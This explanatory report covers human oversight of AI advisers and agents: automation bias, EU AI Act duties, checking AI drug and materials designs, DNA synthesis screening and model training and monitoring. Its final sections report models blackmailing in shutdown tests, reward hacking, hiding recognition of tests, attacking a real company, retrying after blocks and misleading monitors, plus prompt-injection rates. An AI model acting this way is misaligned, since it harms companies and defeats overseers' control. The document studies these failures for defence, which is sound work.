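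*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations of an AI's recommendations can make people rely on it too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A spreadsheet whose figures the finance director can trace to the rival's accounts is therefore more useful to the supplier than ten pages of fluent argument.

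### Recording forecasts before reading the advice

According to the same summary, people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The medical supplier could ask each board member to write down a forecast before opening the AI's memo. Anyone who later changes their forecast then has to notice the change and can explain it.

Suppose the AI gives an 80 percent chance that the rival will keep its ten largest customers for six months, and the finance director gives 50 percent. The supplier can later score both forecasts. A common method, in which lower scores are better, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

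| Outcome | AI's score | Finance director's score |
|---|---|---|
| The customers stay | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| At least one leaves | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

One result is little evidence of an adviser's skill, and even ten may be too few. An adviser that is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. The supplier should also score forecasts about ordinary matters, such as next month's sales, to build up a record faster, though accurate sales forecasts don't guarantee that the AI will judge takeovers well.

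Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that scoring helps people reject bad advice. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the other participants, but they still followed more than half of the bad advice. A board that waits a year for feedback will probably improve less.

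### Independent advice and a second model

The managers who discussed Nvidia with their peers improved their forecasts, which is some evidence that asking other people helps. The discussion helps most if those people haven't already read the AI's answer. If the finance director, the lawyers and an outside consultant all consult the same AI before the meeting, the chief executive may hear the AI's answer from all of them.

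Asking a second AI is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Two copies of one model share their weights, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Both models may also receive the same faulty accounts, and the second may come to agree with the first after reading its argument. When Anthropic put an AI "CEO" in charge of its AI shopkeeper, the two shared many blind spots.

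The supplier can make the second opinion more independent by choosing a model from another company, giving it the original documents without the first model's answer, and asking for the strongest case against the purchase. It should also test both models on past takeovers that went badly. If they approve the same bad deals, their agreement on a new one is only weak evidence that it is a good deal. A fixed rule, such as refusing any purchase that would leave the supplier with less than six months of cash, can help where a second model would not.

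### Freedom to refuse

All these measures depend on someone being willing to reject the AI's advice, and there is less evidence on how to encourage this than there is for the other measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen should therefore make refusing as quick as approving, and should require a written reason for approval if it requires one for refusal.

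Fear of blame is harder to remove. The supplier can promise to judge a refusal by what the person knew at the time, and to apply the same standard to people who follow the advice. It can also give the reviewer a manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's output. The planted requests let the supplier reward people for refusing when they should.

Reviewers also need a fallback for when they refuse. If the medical supplier has no other way to order insulin, its purchasing manager will feel pressure to approve a doubtful order late on a Friday. The manager can refuse much more easily if staff can still place orders by hand.

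### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
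- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

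These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sensibly names automation bias and requires a real ability to override the system. But it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review in a day, and no minimum share of errors that person must catch. A trained reviewer with a stop button and 1,000 requests a day might catch very few of the bad ones.

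Many strategic advisers will also fall outside the article. An AI that recommends which employees to dismiss would normally count as high-risk, because employment is one of the listed areas, but one that recommends buying a rival generally would not, even if the purchase later led to hundreds of job losses. The medical supplier's board would have to set its own rules for that decision.

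## Scientific discovery: checking results and controlling production

Like an AI strategic adviser, an AI system that designs drugs doesn't need to contact carriers or place orders, so a company can run it on a computer with no network connection.

A drug company still has to take designs out of the building to gain anything from them. Suppose it keeps its design system behind an air gap, and a chemist copies one promising molecule onto a sheet of paper. Chemists can write the structure of a typical drug in about 50 characters, or 400 bits. A contract laboratory makes the molecule, and eventually a clinic gives it to volunteers. If it damages their livers, the air gap will not have protected them, because the harm came from the design the company wanted.

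Unlike a trading firm, the drug company can test a design for months before relying on it, and the design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

### Mistakes, malicious requests and hidden defects

A design can be faulty because the model's predictions were wrong. The drug might have no effect, or it might poison people.

A user can also ask for something harmful, such as a toxin. Testing won't help then, because the system is doing what the user wants and a successful test only confirms that the toxin works. Other people have to refuse to make the toxin or supply its ingredients.

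A design with a hidden defect passes the usual tests and causes harm later. The defect could be accidental, or it could be deliberate if the model is misaligned or an attacker has tampered with it.

Urbina and colleagues (2022) showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* how easily a useful system can be misused. Their software designed drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. Nobody made any of them, and their toxicity was only predicted, so we don't know how many of the new ones would have been poisonous. Developers can try to withhold dangerous knowledge from a general-purpose model, but a drug company needs software that can predict toxicity.

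### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a company can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. It could therefore safely accept that answer from a system it didn't trust at all.

This works only if people state what they want precisely enough to test for it, and if the test doesn't depend on the system that produced the answer. Scientific results vary a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

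| Result | How people check it | Typical time | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program checks every step | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| A material's property | A laboratory makes a sample and measures it | Days to months | Whether the sample is what the laboratory thinks it is |
| A drug's short-term toxicity | Tests in cells, animals and volunteers | Months to years | Rare reactions, and patients unlike those in the tests |
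| A drug's long-term effects | Doctors follow patients | Years to decades | Harm that nobody connects with the drug |

A drug's long-term effects are the hardest to check because testing them requires people to take the drug. Doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol for about three decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in their daughters. Observing this effect meant waiting for the daughters to grow up, and a better design system would not have shortened that wait.

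### What a proof checker leaves open

To get a computer-checked proof, a mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel contains no AI, and people can read its code. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof pass, but mathematicians can guard against this by running the proof through a second checker that someone else wrote.

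The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what its readers think. Suppose the medical supplier wants a proof that its software never promises more insulin than the supplier has. An engineer writes the theorem as "stock minus orders is never below zero", using Lean's natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from zero upwards. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem is therefore true and easy to prove, but the software could still promise five boxes when there are three in stock.

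A theorem can also be true because it applies to nothing, as in "Every dose above 5 milligrams and below 3 milligrams is safe." A proof may also rest on an extra assumption its author slipped in. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reviewer can find these quickly.

People therefore still have to read the theorem and its definitions, but these are often much shorter than the proof. The engineer could also try the definitions on simple cases, such as an order for five boxes with three in stock. The difficulty is much greater for drugs, because proving that a drug is safe would require an accurate mathematical description of the human body, which nobody has.

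### The dispute over A-Lab

Materials scientists can make and measure a sample and still disagree about what it is. The best-known example involves A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab as a way for experiments to keep up with computer predictions.

As *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes it, A-Lab works in a loop:

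1. Calculations select compounds that should be stable.
2. Language models trained on published papers propose recipes.
3. Robots carry out the recipes.
4. A program identifies each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that appears when X-rays scatter off the rows of atoms in a crystal.
5. If a recipe fails, the system proposes an improved one.

According to Chemistry World, the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon described "very serious problems" with the analysis and joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to examine it more fully.

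In the resulting paper, Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One reason was that different crystal structures can produce very similar diffraction patterns. In the predicted structures, each element had its own positions, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. A product that looked like a new, ordered compound could therefore be a disordered one that chemists already knew.

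Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, defended the experiment as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also accepted that a human could analyse the diffraction data better.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues then reanalysed the patterns by hand in *Author Correction* (2026). They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of those successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

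The corrected success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63 percent, is still good evidence that a robotic laboratory can make most of the compounds it aims for. But the correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty, which was the more exciting part of the original claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that real experimental evidence isn't enough, because a claim of discovery also depends on how people classify the result and compare it with earlier findings. The problem has also occurred outside A-Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper showing that MatterGen, a model that designs materials, had proposed compounds from its own training data.

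A company with an automated laboratory can have an outside expert reanalyse some of its results. An expert who rechecked 10 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes, chosen at random, would have had about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the four doubtful ones.

Checking every design may be impossible. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try to make them all. The predictions are also disputed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

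### An AI-designed drug in trials

Drug regulators require companies to test a drug on a few people before they test it on many. This limits the harm from a bad design, much as releasing software to a few servers first does.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how many people are in each trial phase and what share of drugs move on. The last column below uses the upper end of each range, with 300 people for phase 2, and counts everyone in the trial as taking the drug.

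| Stage | People | Share of drugs that move on | What it would catch | Chance of seeing a side effect that hits 1 person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and animal tests | None | Not given | Strong poisons | None, if only humans react |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | About 70% | Common, fast side effects; doses that are too high | 10% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | About 33% | Drugs that don't seem to work; common side effects in patients | 26% |
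| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 25–30% | Drugs no better than the alternative; less common side effects | 95% |

At these rates, only about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Even a trial with 3,000 people has a 26 percent chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, and doctors might not recognise a single case. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, when far more people are taking it. These reports can reveal rare and slow harms, but only after some patients have suffered them.

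Rentosertib has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and used AI to choose the protein it targets and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks (Xu et al., 2025). The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

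That is encouraging, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the uncertainty ranges around their averages overlap. The trial also showed possible side effects. Liver problems and diarrhoea were among the main reasons patients stopped taking the drug.

A further analysis, published in *Nature Biotechnology* on 7 September 2026, found that rentosertib may reverse predicted ageing (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*). It used six "ageing clocks", formulas that estimate a person's biological age from their proteins. This is weak evidence about long-term effects, because a clock can give a lower age after 12 weeks without the patient living any longer. The only way to find out whether patients live longer is to wait.

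Two days later, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first phase 3 patient a dose. If rentosertib's odds match those of the average drug at this stage, it has roughly a one in four chance of succeeding.

The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, although people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because Nimbus found it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other AI candidates have failed, one in phase 1 and another in phase 2a, which shows that clinical trials are screening out unsuitable drugs.

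### Tests the designer can't predict

A trial can catch a hidden defect only if the defect shows up during the trial. An accidental defect is as likely to show up in one suitable test as in another, but a deliberate one could be harder to find, because a misaligned model that knew which tests the company ran could choose a defective molecule that still passed them.

The company can make this harder by varying its tests. Suppose there are 100 possible safety tests, the company can run 20, and a defect would show up in only five of the 100. If the company picks its 20 at random after the design is final, it has about a 68 percent chance of including at least one of those five. If it always runs the same 20 and the model has learned to avoid detection by them, it has no chance of catching the defect.

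The model must have no access to the random choice of tests, and a separate laboratory should run them. The company will still need to run the tests that regulators require, so random tests can only supplement those. Random tests also can't reveal a defect that takes ten years to appear.

### Control at the point of production

Testing doesn't stop a user who wants a harmful product, so someone has to control the materials, machines and laboratories needed to make that product from a design.

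Chemical suppliers can check who a customer is, whether the order fits the customer's work, and whether the law restricts the chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, lists toxic chemicals and ingredients that member countries must control. It also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But a supplier who compares orders with a list won't recognise a newly designed poison, so it becomes more important to know the customer.

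Laboratories can require a review before risky work starts, in addition to the physical containment that protects staff from pathogens. Under a 2026 US policy, everyone involved in government-funded life science research must confirm that the work falls outside certain prohibited categories before funding or research can go ahead (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office). A laboratory can also make a few milligrams of an unfamiliar chemical before it makes a kilogram. Limiting the quantity is much less useful for a virus, which can multiply after it escapes.

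In biology, DNA synthesis is an especially useful place to intervene. Specialist companies make DNA to order from a sequence of letters that a customer sends them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step, where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, as the main point for intercepting misuse.

Many suppliers screen orders by comparing them with a database of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this works mainly for known threats and their close variants. The comparison can also flag harmless sequences from regulated organisms. Suppliers can add a separate protection by checking the customer, but this doesn't replace checking the sequence.

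In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether suppliers' screening would recognise dangerous proteins that AI software had redesigned, and found that some tools couldn't do so reliably. They worked confidentially with the makers of the screening software, who updated it during the project. After the update, the tools detected an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to still work, according to the team's report *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

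The repair is a good example of defenders fixing a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the team used only computers to judge whether the proteins would work, so the 3 percent that got through may include harmless ones. The 97 percent figure also applies only to the kinds of sequence the team tested, and a later design method might produce sequences the updated tools don't recognise.

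### Screening a million orders

Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, so even an accurate screen is expensive to run. Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous. The screen detects 97 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| | Dangerous orders | Harmless orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 × 0.97 = 9.7 | 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | About 990,000 |
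| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

The screen catches about 10 dangerous orders and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flagged order in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewing the flagged orders at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Those reviewers would face the same approval fatigue as users of a coding agent.

Checking the customer can reduce the number of orders that specialists must review. An established vaccine laboratory, for example, would usually pass quickly. If this second check clears 98 percent of the harmless orders and wrongly clears 5 percent of the dangerous ones, about 200 harmless orders and 9 dangerous ones remain, and specialists could spend hours on each.

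Suppliers could try to catch more by flagging more kinds of sequence. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* tested one broader definition of a worrying sequence and found it produced 4.5 times as many flags. The same increase here would mean 45,000 orders to review.

An average of 9.7 out of 10 also leaves a substantial chance of a miss. If the screen has an independent 3 percent chance of missing each dangerous order, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. A company could accept that risk for most products, but for a virus that can spread from person to person, one miss could be enough. The customer would still need considerable skill to turn the DNA into a working virus.

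### Automated laboratories

The difficulty of laboratory work is a safeguard. A chemist who reads a recipe before following it may notice that it makes something poisonous or calls for heating a sealed container. An automated laboratory may carry out a recipe without anyone having read it.

*Generative design of inorganic materials* describes mobile robots that make a chemical, analyse it and start the next step without human input. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. Reviewing each synthesis for ten minutes would take a chemist 608 hours.

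Other laboratories keep an expert involved. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. The system checks its own work, but *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it still needs an expert. Self-checks can catch slips such as a wrong volume, but they aren't reliable if the model is misaligned or the user is malicious.

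An automated laboratory can replace part of the missing human check with hard limits, as a warehouse does for its robots. The robots' control software could accept only chemicals on an approved list, cap the amount of each product, and reject temperatures and pressures outside a safe range. A person would review only the requests outside those limits. These limits will prevent many accidents, but ordinary ingredients can produce something dangerous, so the laboratory also needs to screen the intended product and check who is asking for it.

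Benchtop DNA synthesisers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. An AI system connected to one could design a sequence and make it without involving anyone else. The machine therefore needs a built-in check that stops it from running until separate screening software has approved the sequence.

### Gaps in coverage and law

The United States adopted rules for these machines on 5 November 2026, as part of a new national screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

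Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. New benchtop machines must not run any job without authorisation from such software, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

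NIST will also test the screening software and the suppliers, which is an improvement on letting companies vouch for themselves. But the policy applies only to recipients of federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding.

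Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story relaying a report in *Science*, point out further gaps. The policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own, although it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money to do it.

Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them. The House bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise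 the letter.

Mehta and Hopkins describe a proposed EU law that would require all sellers and manufacturers to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue, but they don't expect the EU to adopt it before 2027. The UK has voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although some of its large suppliers follow an industry standard. An American requirement also affects foreign suppliers that want to sell to American customers, who buy about 30–40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA.

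Partial coverage lowers the detection rate. If 80 percent of orders went through the screen in the example, and the ten dangerous orders were spread evenly, it would catch 7.8 of them instead of 9.7. It could catch far fewer in practice, because someone planning harm has a reason to look for a supplier that doesn't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. It also says policies should avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

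Without waiting for these laws, a drug company can limit its purchases to suppliers that screen every order, replace old benchtop machines that have no built-in check, and stop its design system from sending anything to a supplier or synthesiser without a person's approval.

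## The model's own behaviour: training, testing and monitoring

A drug company can stop its design system from contacting suppliers, but the medical supplier's purchasing agent has to contact manufacturers every day. Caps limit how much the agent can order, though it still chooses which medicines to buy, whom to buy them from and what to write in its emails. A cap of €5,000 per order won't stop it from spending €4,000 on the wrong drug or misleading a manufacturer about a delivery. The supplier depends on how the model tends to behave in any decision the limits don't cover.

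### Tendencies and limits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options (Carlsmith, 2025, *Giving AIs safe motivations*). A spending cap removes an option. Anthropic says that training, instructions and filters shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do, so they make a bad choice less likely but still possible.

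Suppose an attacker takes over the purchasing agent once a year, and the agent can commit the supplier to €400,000 before anyone stops it. Better training that made takeovers ten times rarer would cut the average annual loss to €40,000, and so would a cap that stopped the agent at €40,000. But with training alone, a single attack could still cost the supplier €400,000.

A cap is also easier to check. An engineer can send an order above the cap and see whether the ordering system rejects it. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, the engineer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real work.

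Small changes in wording can change how a model tends to behave. Anthropic replayed part of a security exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. Claude acted against the company's website in about 69 percent of unmodified replays. When the researchers added a notice saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and a forceful note from the user brought it to zero. Clear instructions are therefore useful, but attackers can also give the model instructions.

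### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on training. It uses fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to do something wrong. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other scenarios give the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

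Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think Claude, in an unfamiliar role, fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three scenarios:

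| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked with far less text, even though it looked much less like the test because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only advised them. Claude wrote the answers and then revised each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training.

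Training on scenarios like the test was less reliable in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who trains on a test also can't rely on it afterwards, because a good score may no longer be evidence of how the model behaves more widely.

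In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. This was a fairly easy test, because the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

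Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that training a model on explanatory documents affects what it learns afterwards. Two models with identical alignment training could learn different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The misaligned documents made its behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of conversation and agent work. OpenAI used a different model and different documents from Anthropic, so these results don't refute Anthropic's findings, but they are a reason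 not to assume that those findings apply to every vendor's model.

Doubts have also come from within Anthropic. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because training can greatly reduce a particular failure, even in tests that look unlike the training, while developers still can't predict whether it will cover other situations, such as buying insulin, which none of the tests above involved.

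Training can also make a model behave worse. If a flawed exercise rewards cheating, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises it could pass by cheating. In a simulation based on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, that model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight production models never did. When Anthropic froze and reviewed its real training exercises in April 2026, it found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms.

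### Tests that a model can recognise

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. Researchers then found that the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, which made the score less reassuring than it first seemed.

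Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves 2 percent of the time otherwise. If it detects nine tests out of ten, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.2 percent, a tenth of the real rate.

A model's written reasoning may not mention that it has recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. One AI translates a set of activations into ordinary text, and a second AI tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to carry information about the original numbers.

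In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using this method found cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. After its 2026 incidents, which its earlier tests had not predicted, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that the models could not solve within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Nobody knows how often they would do the same to a real company.

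The medical supplier can make its test more realistic by running a new agent alongside its staff for a month. The agent would read real emails and stock counts, while the ordering system recorded its orders without sending them. The agent might still notice that manufacturers never replied. The test would also be too short to find rare errors. At 30,000 orders a year, a month would produce about 2,500. If none contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 36 a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

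### How often prompt injection succeeds

Some tendencies are easier to measure because an attacker is trying to make the model fail. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6 percent of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

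Suppose the medical supplier's agent reads ten hostile documents a day, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of taking it over. The expected number of compromises is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a day, or an average of one every 100 days. The chance of at least one is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) in the first 100 days and 97 percent in the first year.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The agent really receives ten hostile documents a day. Many companies will receive fewer.
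- The benchmark's attacks are about as effective as those the agent will meet, and the supplier's software doesn't make the model easier or harder to fool.
- Each document is a separate first attempt, so attackers don't learn from their failures.
- Each compromise ends with the task. If the agent saves the hostile instructions to its memory, it may read them again every time it starts.

The assumption that attempts are independent may be wrong. If 100 attempts each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5 percent of the time, which is more than the 5–6 percent that Anthropic reports. Rounding could explain the difference, since a rate of 0.06 percent rounds to 0.1 percent and would give 5.8 percent. The difference could also arise because attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker could exploit that by testing documents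 on a private copy of the agent and sending one that works to every company that uses that agent.

The supplier can reduce the number of hostile documents without improving the model. If its email system passes on messages only from known manufacturers, and this removes nine out of ten hostile documents, the expected interval rises to 1,000 days. The remaining documents may be more dangerous, because they come from manufacturers' stolen accounts.

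### Blocking actions before they happen

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as safe and unsafe actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to judge each action that the user hasn't already allowed, before the agent carries it out. Anthropic says the classifier stops about 83 percent of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands.

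If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 20 of them overreach, a classifier with those rates would stop about 17 and miss three or four. It would also block about 40 harmless actions. About seven in ten blocks would therefore be false alarms, which may be tolerable for someone reviewing about two blocks a day.

The 83 percent is an average, and the classifier may do much worse on a particular problem. Anthropic ran the records of three of its 2026 incidents through the classifier, which blocked 66 percent of one model's actions, 55 percent of another's and only 7 percent of the third's. The third model's work may have looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

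Blocking an action doesn't always end the attempt. In a few further replays, Claude Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. For its own security tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The supplier could do the same when its agent attempts an unauthorised payment, but the supplier wouldn't want one oddly worded email to halt all its purchasing.

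### What monitoring records and misses

Monitoring means watching what a system does so that someone can intervene. A monitor can record what the agent reads, its written reasoning, the tools it uses, its network traffic and, if the company controls the model, its activations. It can check actions as they happen or review them later.

Later review costs less but leaves more time for harm. At 20 orders an hour of up to €5,000 each, the purchasing agent could commit €1.2 million during the 12 hours before a morning review. A review of only some records may also miss the problem. If the supplier checks a random tenth of its agent's tasks, it has a 10 percent chance of seeing a single bad task and about a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one of five.

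Even complete records can make an attack look normal. Anthropic points out that if a hostile document makes an agent send data to an outsider through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting documents before the model reads them, although this takes time and misses some attacks.

An agent's reasoning can help or mislead a monitor. In the replays, a monitor that reviewed records afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 percent. Yet the same monitor would probably have missed another model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. A company could run two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, and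 investigate when either raises an alarm.

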